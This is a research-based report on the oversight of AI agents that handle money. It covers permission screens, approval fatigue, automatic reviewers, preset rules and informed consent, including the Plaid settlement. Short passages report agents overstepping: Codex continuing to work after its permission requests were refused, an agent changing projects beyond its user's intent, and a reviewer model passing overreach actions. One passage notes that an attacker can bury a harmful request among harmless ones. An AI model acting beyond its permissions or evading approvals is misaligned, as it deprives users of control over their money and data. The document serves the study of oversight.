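Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied software practitioners, who ought to understand agents better than most people. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 practitioners, most of whom used AI tools every day. They then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Coding agents often ask before they run a command, change a file or connect to an outside service, so their users make decisions similar to those that users of financial agents make.

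In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did. In the interviews, where people described their understanding in their own words, almost half said they had only a partial understanding or none. One interviewee understood only the output and "observable things". Interviewees could see what an agent had changed, but some were unsure how it decided what to do, when it would ask permission or how it used their data. The survey and the interviews asked about understanding differently, so the gap does not prove that the survey respondents were overconfident. However, 63% of survey respondents doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed.

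Most practitioners learned what an agent had done by checking its work. In the survey, 74% reviewed the changes directly and 67% looked at the agent's logs or the record of its reasoning. These checks missed some activity. One interviewee could not tell what the main agent's helper agents were doing. Another, who was using OpenAI's Codex to fix a fault, refused several of its permission requests. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the user could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

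A practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent stayed within its technical permissions but did more than its user intended. A customer who shares a bank password just to get a spending summary likewise gives an agent the ability to do more than they intend.

Practitioners also overlooked information on their screens. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time, and 42% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information.

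These figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online communities. Mistakes are also easier to find and undo in coding than in banking, since a programmer can compare two versions of a file and often restore the old one. Still, if people who work with software for a living can't tell what an agent is doing out of sight, most bank customers probably can't either.

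Earlier research found similar gaps in users' understanding. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users learned what agents could do mostly by trial and error. Some typed only the first step of a task, expecting to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. *PrivWeb* (2025) covered agents that operate a screen for the user. Participants were unsure what these agents collected, and many worried about their accounts and passwords. One thought the agent could collect everything in the browser.

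### What stays hidden when an agent handles money

Users can easily misjudge what a stored login lets an agent do, because a spending summary looks much the same whether the agent has read-only access or the user's bank password. If an agent with the password never moves money, its user may go on believing that it can't.

Users can also miss work that an agent does in the background. The Meta employee with the Signal message might never have known that Muse could read it if Muse hadn't mentioned it. An activity log helps if the user opens it, but it shows only what the agent has done, not what else it can do.

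A remembered permission is even harder to notice, because it stops the agent from asking. When a dot sends a message without asking for approval, its user cannot tell whether it treated the message as routine, relied on an earlier approval or made a mistake. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may keep approving similar requests because they are tired or in a hurry, so repeated approval is weak evidence of what they want in future. This is a risk for any agent that learns from its user's habits.

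Financial agents leave room for several mistaken beliefs about their scope of authority:

| What the user may believe | What may be true | Where this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| It can only look at my account, because I have only asked it questions | Its login also lets it pay bills and change settings | Agents that use the customer's bank password |
| It can see only the account I opened for it | It can read the balances and order history of all my accounts with the firm | Robinhood's trading connection |
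| It can't read an app I never connected | It can read the app's notifications | Muse on Android phones |
| It can only read while I am away | This is true of research it starts by itself, but not of a task I gave it | Dots |
| It will show me a payment screen before I owe anything | It can accept a contract by message, with no card payment | Any agent that can send messages |
| My approval covered one message | The agent may apply it to later messages | Dots |
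| The brokerage is checking its trades | The brokerage says it does not supervise the agent | Robinhood's in-app agent |
| Deleting the app ends its access | The company may still have my login | Agents that use the customer's bank password |

No study has measured how common these beliefs are among users of financial agents. Some users will also make the opposite mistake. Someone who thinks a read-only connection could empty their account may refuse it and miss a useful overdraft warning. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% said they were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other permissions. Telling customers clearly that a connection is read-only could therefore protect them and also encourage cautious ones to accept it.

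### What people asked ChatGPT and Gemini to do with money

*From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) examines people's actual behaviour rather than their stated intentions. It analyses 1.5 million messages to ChatGPT and Gemini from 6,304 users in the US and India who volunteered their chat histories in return for payment.

The researchers used software to split long chats into single-topic conversations and trained a model to pick out those about finance. A second model sorted these by purpose, such as comparing products or moving money. The researchers had assigned nearly every purpose to one of three levels of authority. "Inform" means the user wants facts or an explanation, "shape" means they want analysis or advice, and "act" means they want the AI to carry something out.

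| Level | Example of a request | Finance conversations, US | Finance conversations, India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explain how compound interest works | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | Advise me on whether to refinance | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | Send £500 to John through PayPal | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one conversation can include several kinds of request. Half of the US users and 44% of the Indian users discussed financial services at least once in the three months covered, but 0.8% of US users and 0.4% of Indian users asked the AI to act. The share of requests for the AI to both decide what to do and move the money, such as finding the best savings account and transferring the balance, rounded to zero in both countries.

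These percentages represent only about 45 of nearly 15,000 conversations in the US (0.3%) and about 13 of more than 13,000 in India (0.1%). Bilal and colleagues describe the requests to act as almost entirely budgeting and tracking, but in their breakdown, 62% of the US requests to carry out a specific instruction mentioned payments or transfers and 31% mentioned budgeting. The categories depend on keywords and can overlap, so a budgeting request that names a payment app could count as both. With so few cases, it is hard to say what users typically wanted.

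The model that sorted the requests also made mistakes, scoring about 0.71 in tests on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels, where 1 is perfect. Real requests to act were so rare that the researchers added examples written by an AI model, which made up 82% to 96% of the training examples for these categories. If real users phrase such requests differently, the model could have missed many of them. But even if it missed four out of five, requests to act would make up only about 1.5% of US finance conversations.

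The three levels describe the job the user gives the AI, which is not quite the same as how much judgment the user hands over. If someone asks which fund to buy, and buys it without further thought, they have let the AI make the decision, but the request counts as "shape". A request to pay a specific payee an exact amount counts as "act", even though the user has made the decision. Bilal and colleagues urge regulators to look at how AI shapes decisions as well as whether it executes them.

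The main reason not to apply these results to current products is that the chats date from August to October 2025, months before Robinhood's agent connection, Muse and dots launched. Few people in the study had an AI that could have done what they asked, and many may have known not to try. Bilal and colleagues present their figures as a baseline for measuring later change, and the figures are better suited to that than to estimating what people do with always-on agents.

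### What people say they would allow

PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that 24% of consumers would let an AI agent shop and pay, and that 50% of Americans have already bought something with AI's help. In the chat histories, only 0.8% of US users asked an AI to act, so there seems to be a wide gap between how many people say they would let an agent act for them and how many do.

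However, one figure measures what people say they would accept in 2026, while the other measures what people asked two chatbots to do during three months of 2025. Some of the gap may exist because saying yes in a survey commits people to nothing, and some must reflect the lack of tools that could make payments. The available data don't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

More recently, some people have delegated to agents when a product allowed it. Customers have opened Robinhood's agent trading accounts, for example, but they chose to try a new product, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how many people in general would do the same.

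How willing people say they are to use an AI agent also depends heavily on the question. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* reports that nearly 70% of US adults were open to using an AI assistant for at least one routine task. That survey covered 54 possible uses (PYMNTS, *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*), so someone who wanted help with only one would count. In another survey, about 30% said they would let an assistant manage certain personal tasks independently (PYMNTS, *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants*).

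Users are most reluctant to let an agent make payments. In a survey of 1,000 US adults for the payments company NMI, reported by The Paypers, 63% would let AI enter discount codes at the checkout. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that some people would even let an agent fill a shopping cart, but most of them did not want it to pay. The few who would accept automatic payments mainly had in mind routine purchases, cheap items or payments under strict rules set in advance.

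UK consumers appear to want help with much bigger decisions. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that one in five adults were open to AI making decisions for them. Interest was strongest in debt advice, pensions and investments, where the choices feel complex or the stakes are high. The figure comes from a question about AI that acts by itself within goals set in advance, according to Pensions Age's *AI to 'transform' financial services by 2030*.

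The two findings are compatible. People may most want an agent's help with decisions they find difficult but still not want it to have their card details. An agent that recommends a pension and leaves the customer to apply would suit both preferences.

### Older people and ordinary bank customers

No published study appears to have observed older people, people with low financial literacy or ordinary bank customers using a financial agent. *What If My Face Gets Scanned Without Consent* (2026) examined older adults' experiences with biometric payment, which is relevant to the face scan in ChatGPT Wallet but not to whether an older user understands what a dot can do between scans.

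The survey behind the Mills Review is the closest evidence on what ordinary customers think their agents can do. It covered more than 5,000 UK consumers of financial services, according to mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers*, but it measured attitudes and reported use, without observing anyone using an agent. About 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and the review found limited awareness that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. Customers used to complaining about a bank may wrongly expect the same protection when a chatbot gives bad advice.

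The law firm Addleshaw Goddard highlights the review's finding that 45% of consumers saw no benefit from AI in day-to-day finance, and 24% said nothing would encourage them to use it. These groups were disproportionately older and on lower incomes. Bilal and colleagues studied chat histories from a much younger group. Of their US users, 58% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 29% of US adults. More than half lived in households with incomes under $50,000, but the researchers did not report results by income.

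Other research suggests that some people who struggle with banking are quick to try new tools. *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers*, from the industry body The Payments Association, reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults, in which vulnerable adults adopted AI and digital banking tools faster than other customers. The survey used the FCA's broad definition of vulnerability, which includes poor health and bereavement as well as low financial literacy. 59% of adults met that definition, so the result does not contradict the reluctance among older and poorer people.

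In the same survey, 17% of vulnerable adults had left a banking or payment task unfinished, compared with 5% of others, and the most common request was for easier access to a human. An agent could finish banking and payment tasks for vulnerable adults, but someone who has trouble completing a payment may also have trouble spotting a wrong one.

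## Asking each time, automatic review or rules set in advance: an experiment

A user can decide on each of an agent's actions as it comes up, leave the decisions to a second program such as Meta's Sentinel, or write rules before the agent starts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents mostly left users to choose between constant approval requests and review by an AI model, which is hard to inspect and which users can't always control. Rules written in advance appear to offer an alternative, because the user decides once and the agent can stop asking.

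*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared all three designs in an August 2026 experiment with 113 US adults who did not work in software. People who wrote their own rules had the least protection, mainly because they said yes when the agent asked for permission.

### What participants saw

Every participant supervised the same simulated assistant through one day. The assistant sorted the inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Participants received $10 for the session, which took about 11 minutes.

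The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, posting publicly about the trip, deleting an old timesheet and phoning the airport to confirm the flight. No attacker was involved, and some of the extras looked helpful. The screen described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, but did not label it as required or overreach.

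In the first design, participants had to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions before the study. It approved eight and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. In the third, participants first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

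Yan measured how much overreach each design blocked, how many required actions still went through, how often participants had to decide, and how long they took, including time spent setting rules.

### What the rules did and did not change

| Measure | Approve every action (34 people) | Automatic review (44 people) | Rules set in advance (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
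| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan estimates that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking for approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This means that about 1.4 more of the seven overreach actions went unblocked per person. The gap between the rules and automatic review was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

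Several other differences were not significant. The rules saved an estimated 12.9 seconds compared with approving everything, but the interval runs from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. The saving would probably grow over a longer period, since users set the rules only once. Participants had said before the task what outcomes they wanted, and the rules came no closer to these than automatic review did. All three groups gave similar ratings for effort, understanding and control, and felt highly in control. Most required actions went through in every group, though the study was not designed to show that the completion rates were equal.

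Yan extended recruitment to enlarge the rules group, and 19 of its 35 members joined that way, so assignment was not random throughout. Without them, the gap between the rules group and the group asked to approve every action was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so the late recruits did not create the result.

### Why people approved what they had not requested

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

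They also said yes more often than the other groups did to the same requests:

| Share of requests approved | Approve every action | Automatic review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
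| Delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Part of this gap arises because people who had banned access to private information never had to decide about the bank transactions, so those who did decide were probably more permissive. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants would have refused all 46 overreach actions that their rules decided automatically, they would still have approved 54% of the total, against 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that the rules have already dealt with the dangerous cases, but Yan did not test this or any other explanation.

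It is also debatable whether every approval was a mistake. A traveller who reads a request to buy a $25 lounge pass and taps "allow" has arguably given the agent authority to buy it. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which suggests that they thought it was useful. But in 56 cases, a participant received a request for an action after answering "never" when asked about that kind of action minutes earlier, and 24 of those requests were approved. No real money was at stake, so a careless approval had no financial consequences for participants.

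The rules were also rather blunt. A ban on spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport, so "ask me first" was a sensible choice for that category. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, but participants could not have known that when they set the rule, and only 10 of the 35 chose it.

### How often people approve and what they miss

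Yan's experiment was too short to reveal much about approval fatigue. People who were asked to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each of 18 requests, and they blocked slightly more overreach than people who received ten requests. Most of the evidence on fatigue comes from coding agents, which can ask for permission hundreds of times a day.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users could approve that many without being careless. If 2% of an agent's actions are unwanted, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them.

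Anthropic's experiment is more informative. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic review blocked 89% of them. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

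Testers missed roughly five out of six dangerous commands even near the start, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. They may not have read the commands, may not have understood them, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic review the default. Automatic review lets customers leave its agent running for longer.

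The automatic reviewer also made mistakes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier account of the same feature, reports that the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user intended. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as already approved by the user. A household would have the same problem if its dot treated permission to write to the internet provider as permission to accept a contract. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with this tool where the stakes are high.

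*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for fatigue outside the laboratory by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. These results fit a gradual loss of attention, but the agents may also have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more.

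People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are still paying attention. In a laboratory study of 36 people working with a coding agent, participants often missed hidden faults while feeling highly confident, though they readily noticed when the program visibly failed (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026, *Looks Fine to Me*). A payment to the wrong account resembles a hidden fault, because the approval screen looks the same as for a correct payment.

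Some people respond to constant requests for permission by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

### Many requests or few: a worked comparison

Asking for approval less often can protect users better, as an invented example shows. A household's agent takes 40 actions a week, and 2% of them, or about 42 a year, are unwanted. If the agent asks about all 40, the user gets worn down and catches only 30% of the unwanted ones. If it asks about only the five riskiest, the user reads carefully and catches 90% of the unwanted ones among those five. Assuming the user catches none of the others, asking about five works better when those five include more than a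 third of all unwanted actions.

The comparison depends on how many of the unwanted actions end up among the five. Let *q* be that share. The number that get through each week is then

asking about all 40: 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56

asking about five: 0.8 × (1 − 0.9*q*)

The first rule lets through about 29 unwanted actions a year. The second varies widely:

| Unwanted actions that fall among the five | Unwanted actions that get through in a year |
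|---|---|
| All | 4 |
| Three quarters | 14 |
| Half | 23 |
| One third | 29 |
| One eighth, as if the agent had picked the five at random | 37 |

Asking about five actions is better than asking about everything if those five include more than a third of the unwanted actions. In general, the share they include, *q*, has to exceed the user's catch rate with many requests divided by the catch rate with few, which here is 30% ÷ 90%. An agent that is bad at recognising risk would do better to ask about everything, even if the user is tired.

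If the user still caught 60% when asked about all 40, roughly as in Yan's experiment, the five would have to include more than two thirds of the unwanted actions. Yan's automatic review sent every overreach action to the participant, which is the best possible case, yet that group blocked 54% of them, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action. Cutting the requests from 18 to ten did not make people more careful, though 40 requests over a week might affect people differently from 18 in a few minutes.

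Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the tiring user in more detail. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* requests and then becomes less reliable with each one. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number *n* is

*r*(*n*) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)]

Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. With *C* at 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about 64% of the actions reduced this to 42%, the best result available. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request among dozens of harmless ones. When the simulated system asked about most routine actions, 50 harmless requests were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time.

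The fatigue in this model is an assumption, because none of these studies measured how quickly people tire of approving their own payments. The 30% in the example could therefore be far too low. With *C* at 25, Turan's formula gives the household an average catch rate of 94% over 40 requests, and asking about everything then does better even if all the unwanted actions fall among the five.

The count also treats every mistake as equally bad. Five requests that include the $900 rent payment but not a $4 duplicate charge may protect most of the household's money while missing most of the unwanted actions.

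### What fixed rules can check in a payment

Payments are easier to check automatically than most of what a coding agent does. To apply rules like those in Yan's experiment, a system has to decide which actions count as spending or deleting. Yan built a program that uses a language model to do this and tested it separately from the participants. It failed to stop 14% of the tools in banned categories. A payment already has an amount and a payee, so ordinary software can check the amount against a limit or the payee against an approved list. Turan also says the fatigue argument does not apply where someone can eventually verify the right answer, as with bank fraud.

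*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Each model had a small budget in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The models fell for a seller's trick 141 times, and in 112 of those cases (79%) the seller had charged twice for the same item or asked for more than the listed price. Software that compares each charge with past receipts and the price list could stop both tricks without interrupting the user.

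Such checks matter more for some models than for others. When a seller demanded a second payment, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. Three models completed 79 of the 80 tasks with no payment errors. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which operates the service they used to test the models, and they report only one run of each task per model. The researchers also chose the sellers' tricks, so 79% is not an estimate of how many bad payments a household could block.

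Whether a payment can be reversed is harder to check than its amount. A rule could let refundable purchases through and hold any transfer to a new payee, since the user may not get the money back. But whether an order is refundable depends on the shop's terms, and a rule that relies on the agent's reading of those terms is not independent of the agent.

Fixed rules also can't determine whether the user wants a purchase. The traveller in Yan's experiment had only requested a ride, but the travel insurance and the lounge pass would pass a $50 spending cap, a check for duplicates and probably a list of approved merchants. A cap would limit the loss, and a payment mandate, a signed record of what the user authorised, could communicate that limit to the shop and the bank, but neither would identify the purchases as unrequested.

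### The case for approving every payment

The arithmetic above is compatible with approving every payment, because payments are a small part of what an agent does. If the household's five risky actions a week are its five payments, asking about every payment produces only five requests a week. At eight seconds each, these would take about 35 minutes a year. Someone answering them is in a very different position from a programmer who sees hundreds of commands a day. The makers of Muse and ChatGPT Wallet already promise to ask about every purchase while letting the agent search freely.

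On this view, evidence that people make poor approval decisions is a reason to improve the requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that most approval requests in current products show a bare command on a single line. People may pay more attention when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests, although users can also reject a plan as a matter of taste. Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests should show whether the user could undo the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the user catches them. A wallet could occasionally show a fake payment to an unknown payee and warn anyone who approved it, though customers might resent the test.

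Agents can also time their requests better. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on tasks that included filling a shopping cart. In one version, people checked the work only at the end. In the other, they also checked it at points chosen by a model that weighed the time each check takes against the time needed to find a mistake and redo the work. With the extra checks, people finished 13.54% faster, and 81% preferred them. In a grocery order, the agent might ask about a substitute for an out-of-stock item before choosing other items that depend on it. However, the model minimises time rather than financial loss.

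Supporters can also point out that only the user knows whether they want the lounge pass. About two thirds of the people who had to approve every action refused it, and none of the fixed checks above would have blocked it.

The case for asking each time is weaker for repeat payments, such as a weekly grocery order, because the user may not notice when the payee changes. Software can compare each new order with earlier ones and request approval only when the payee, amount or contents differ. A user who still wants to approve every order would be safer if the screen highlighted what had changed.

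## Whether agreeing to an open-ended agent can be informed consent

An approval screen shows a specific action, but someone who connects an agent to their accounts agrees to actions it has yet to choose, knowing little more than what they read during set-up. A US class action raised a simpler version of this problem before consumer agents existed. It concerned the screens on which people gave their bank logins to Plaid, the company that links apps to banks.

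### What people saw when Plaid asked for their login

In early 2020, anyone linking a bank account to the payment app Venmo saw a screen headed "Venmo uses Plaid to link your bank." Smaller text promised encryption and said that Venmo would never have access to the user's login. A notice just above the large "Continue" button at the bottom, in the smallest type on the screen, said that anyone who continued agreed to Plaid's privacy policy. The user then picked their bank from a list and reached a login page with the bank's logo and colours. Plaid had designed this page and received the username and password entered there.

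This is the plaintiffs' account, as summarised in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2021). The court had to treat their allegations as true at that stage, and the case never went to trial. The US bank PNC had a similar complaint. In American Banker's *Lawsuit against Plaid heightens focus on data privacy issues*, PNC's Karen Larrimer said that the bank had never allowed Plaid to use its logo and did not believe customers understood that the page wasn't PNC's.

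According to the plaintiffs, users thought they were logging in at their bank, so they didn't realise Plaid would keep their login. Users were also wrong about how much Plaid collected. The privacy policy mentioned "account transactions", which a Venmo user could take to mean payments made through Venmo. The plaintiffs alleged that Plaid took all the data the login gave access to, including an average of 3,700 transactions per person, updated it every few hours and sold it to apps. None of the 11 named plaintiffs remembered any prompt to read Plaid's policy.

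In April 2021 Judge Donna Ryu dismissed several claims against Plaid but let those for invasion of privacy and deceit go ahead. Proskauer's *Plaid federal electronic surveillance claims dropped, privacy claims survive* (2021) notes that her ruling did not resolve whether users had given adequate consent, and the parties then settled, leaving the question open. Plaid agreed to pay $58 million, and Ryu gave final approval on 20 July 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Plaid to Pay $58 Million to Settle Data Privacy Class Action* (2022). Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2022), Plaid admitted no fault. Nixon Peabody's *Fintech services provider Plaid Inc. reaches settlement in class action* (2021) estimates that about 98 million people were eligible. That is 59 cents each before legal costs, though only people who filed a claim would share the money.

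Plaid also had to change its screens and its handling of data, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities ISO Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2021). The login page had to explain that the user was giving their details to Plaid, and it could not use the bank's colour scheme. The agreement screen needed a conspicuous link to the privacy policy. Plaid had to delete transaction records that a user's app had never requested, store less data in future, and promote a website where people could disconnect apps and delete their data. These obligations ran for at least three years, so they may have expired.

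The changes dealt with the most serious alleged misunderstanding, which was about who received the login. But users could still agree by pressing "Continue" without opening the policy, and the listed terms did not require Plaid to check whether people understood the new screens.

### How many people knew, and how many read the terms

Survey evidence suggests that the plaintiffs' confusion was common. The Clearing House's *2021 Consumer Survey* (2021) reports that, of 2,013 US users of financial apps, 80% were largely unaware that apps use third parties to collect their data, and 73% did not know the apps had access to the bank username and password they had entered. Only 21% were "extremely aware" that they might have given an app power of attorney to start transactions or make other changes to their account.

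Banks paid for this research. The Clearing House's *New Research Reveals Most Consumers Unaware of Financial Data Collection Practices* (2019) states that 24 financial institutions own the organisation, and those institutions compete with the apps. The 80% figure appears to count everyone who was not "extremely aware", so it probably includes people who had some idea. Banks have faced similar criticism. American Banker's *Bank apps share too much data* describes a Consumer Reports review of ten banking apps, almost all of which used more data than they needed to provide the service.

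Academic interviews outside finance have had similar results. In *It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used* (2023), almost all participants said they didn't know what data websites collected or who received it.

The Clearing House's survey also tested, in a limited way, whether information changes people's minds. Respondents learned about the apps' practices as they answered. By the end, the share who felt confident that their data was private had fallen from 73% to 50%, and 40% said they were less likely to keep using the apps. Many people had agreed to something they liked less once they knew about it. But the other 60% were no less likely to continue, so the fact that someone agreed without knowing about these practices does not prove that they would have refused if they had known.

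One reason for the lack of awareness is that people don't read the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. The researchers recorded how long each person spent on the terms:

| | Privacy policy | Terms of service |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed at normal reading speed | 29 to 32 minutes | 15 to 17 minutes |
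| Average time among people who opened it | 73 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Skipped it entirely | 74% | Nobody could skip it |
| Agreed | 97% | 93% |

NameDrop's terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and to let NameDrop share their data with the US National Security Agency. In the study, 98% of participants missed these clauses.

In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), the same researchers repeated the test with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ". They behaved much like the students, although older people often say they care about privacy.

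People might read more carefully before connecting a bank account than before joining a social network. The NameDrop studies also had no comparison group, so they show how little people read but not what would help. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite an earlier experiment that compared showing a policy on the page with putting it behind a link. When it was behind a link, almost 80% of participants agreed without opening it. Participants who saw it on the page spent close to a minute on its 451 words, which would take nearly two minutes to read at normal speed. Putting a short text in front of people therefore got some of it read.

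### Why an agent is harder to explain than a data connection

Plaid could have written an accurate notice because it knew which records it collected and what it did with them. An agent's maker can't list the agent's future actions, because the user supplies only a goal. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all influence how the agent behaves, so no single company fully controls it.

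A permission screen on a phone covers something definite, such as access to the camera. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) explains that an agent's actions and the data they involve emerge unpredictably while it works. An honest company could therefore describe what its agent can do, how often it makes mistakes and what it can never do, but not what it will do on a given day.

Whether that is enough for informed consent depends on what a person has to know before agreeing. An invented household shows where the answers differ. A woman who shares a joint bank account with her husband tells an agent to "lower my bills" and gives it access to her email and saved logins. In the first month, it makes four changes:

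| Change | Monthly saving | What she may not expect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels a streaming service nobody watches | $15 | Nothing, since she can rejoin at any time |
| Moves the electricity to a cheaper supplier | $12 | An 18-month contract with a $150 exit fee |
| Raises the deductible on the car insurance, the part of a claim the couple pay themselves, from $500 to $1,500 | $20 | One claim would cost $1,000 more, or 50 months of savings |
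| Moves her husband's phone to a smaller plan | $25 | He never agreed |

The agent has done what she asked and saved $72 a month. A spending cap would not have blocked any of its changes, because each one reduces spending.

### Agreeing once, within limits

Supporters of broad consent argue that people routinely delegate decisions. A landlord who hires a letting agent doesn't approve every phone call, and having to do so would remove most of the benefit of hiring one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats delegation to an AI agent as an exercise of the user's own autonomy, and uses agency law to determine when the agent oversteps. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a right to delegate that the user can revoke and that covers only what the user has authorised within their existing account privileges. The paper is mainly about whether platforms may refuse agents,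 but revocation and limited scope are also the two conditions that make broad consent plausible.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives these limits a mathematical form, which it calls a delegation envelope. Organisations already approve rules instead of individual actions, and an agent could work in the same way. An action has to meet four conditions, which concern its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure followed and the institution's rules. The agent can rarely be certain about all four, so it may act only if

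Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R*)

where *R* is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. Suppose the agent is 97% sure of each condition and the four are independent. The probability that all of them hold is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. That would clear a threshold of 80% for cancelling the streaming service, but not one of 99% for changing the insurance, so the agent would have to ask.

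This only works if the agent's probabilities are accurate. If it gave a misreading of "lower my bills" a probability near 100%, it would go ahead with the insurance too. Limits that ordinary software can check are safer. The woman could agree to let the agent cancel subscriptions but not sign contracts longer than a month, change insurance or touch anything in another person's name. She still wouldn't know which subscription it would cancel, but she would know the worst it was allowed to do, so one agreement at the start could reasonably count as informed.

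Her actual instruction had no such limits. To write them, she would have had to think of deductibles in advance, so the company would need to supply the limits as safety defaults.

Revocation, the other condition, would not release her from the electricity contract or its $150 exit fee. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording which terms an agent has accepted, notes that section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, binds people to contracts their electronic agents make, even contracts they do not know about. If that applies here, her contract is valid whether or not her consent was informed.

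### Agreeing to each consequential action

Defenders of a stricter view can point out that people always consent to something in particular. When the woman set up the agent, nobody could have told her about the $150 exit fee, because the agent had not yet found the supplier. By the time it is ready to sign, the fee, contract length and saving are known, so she can understand the offer and refuse it.

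*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) comes close to this position, though it covers website privacy choices rather than money. It proposes an agent that handles routine consent requests itself and passes unclear or high-risk ones to the user. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, some students wanted to preview an email they had told the agent to send, which also supports the stricter view.

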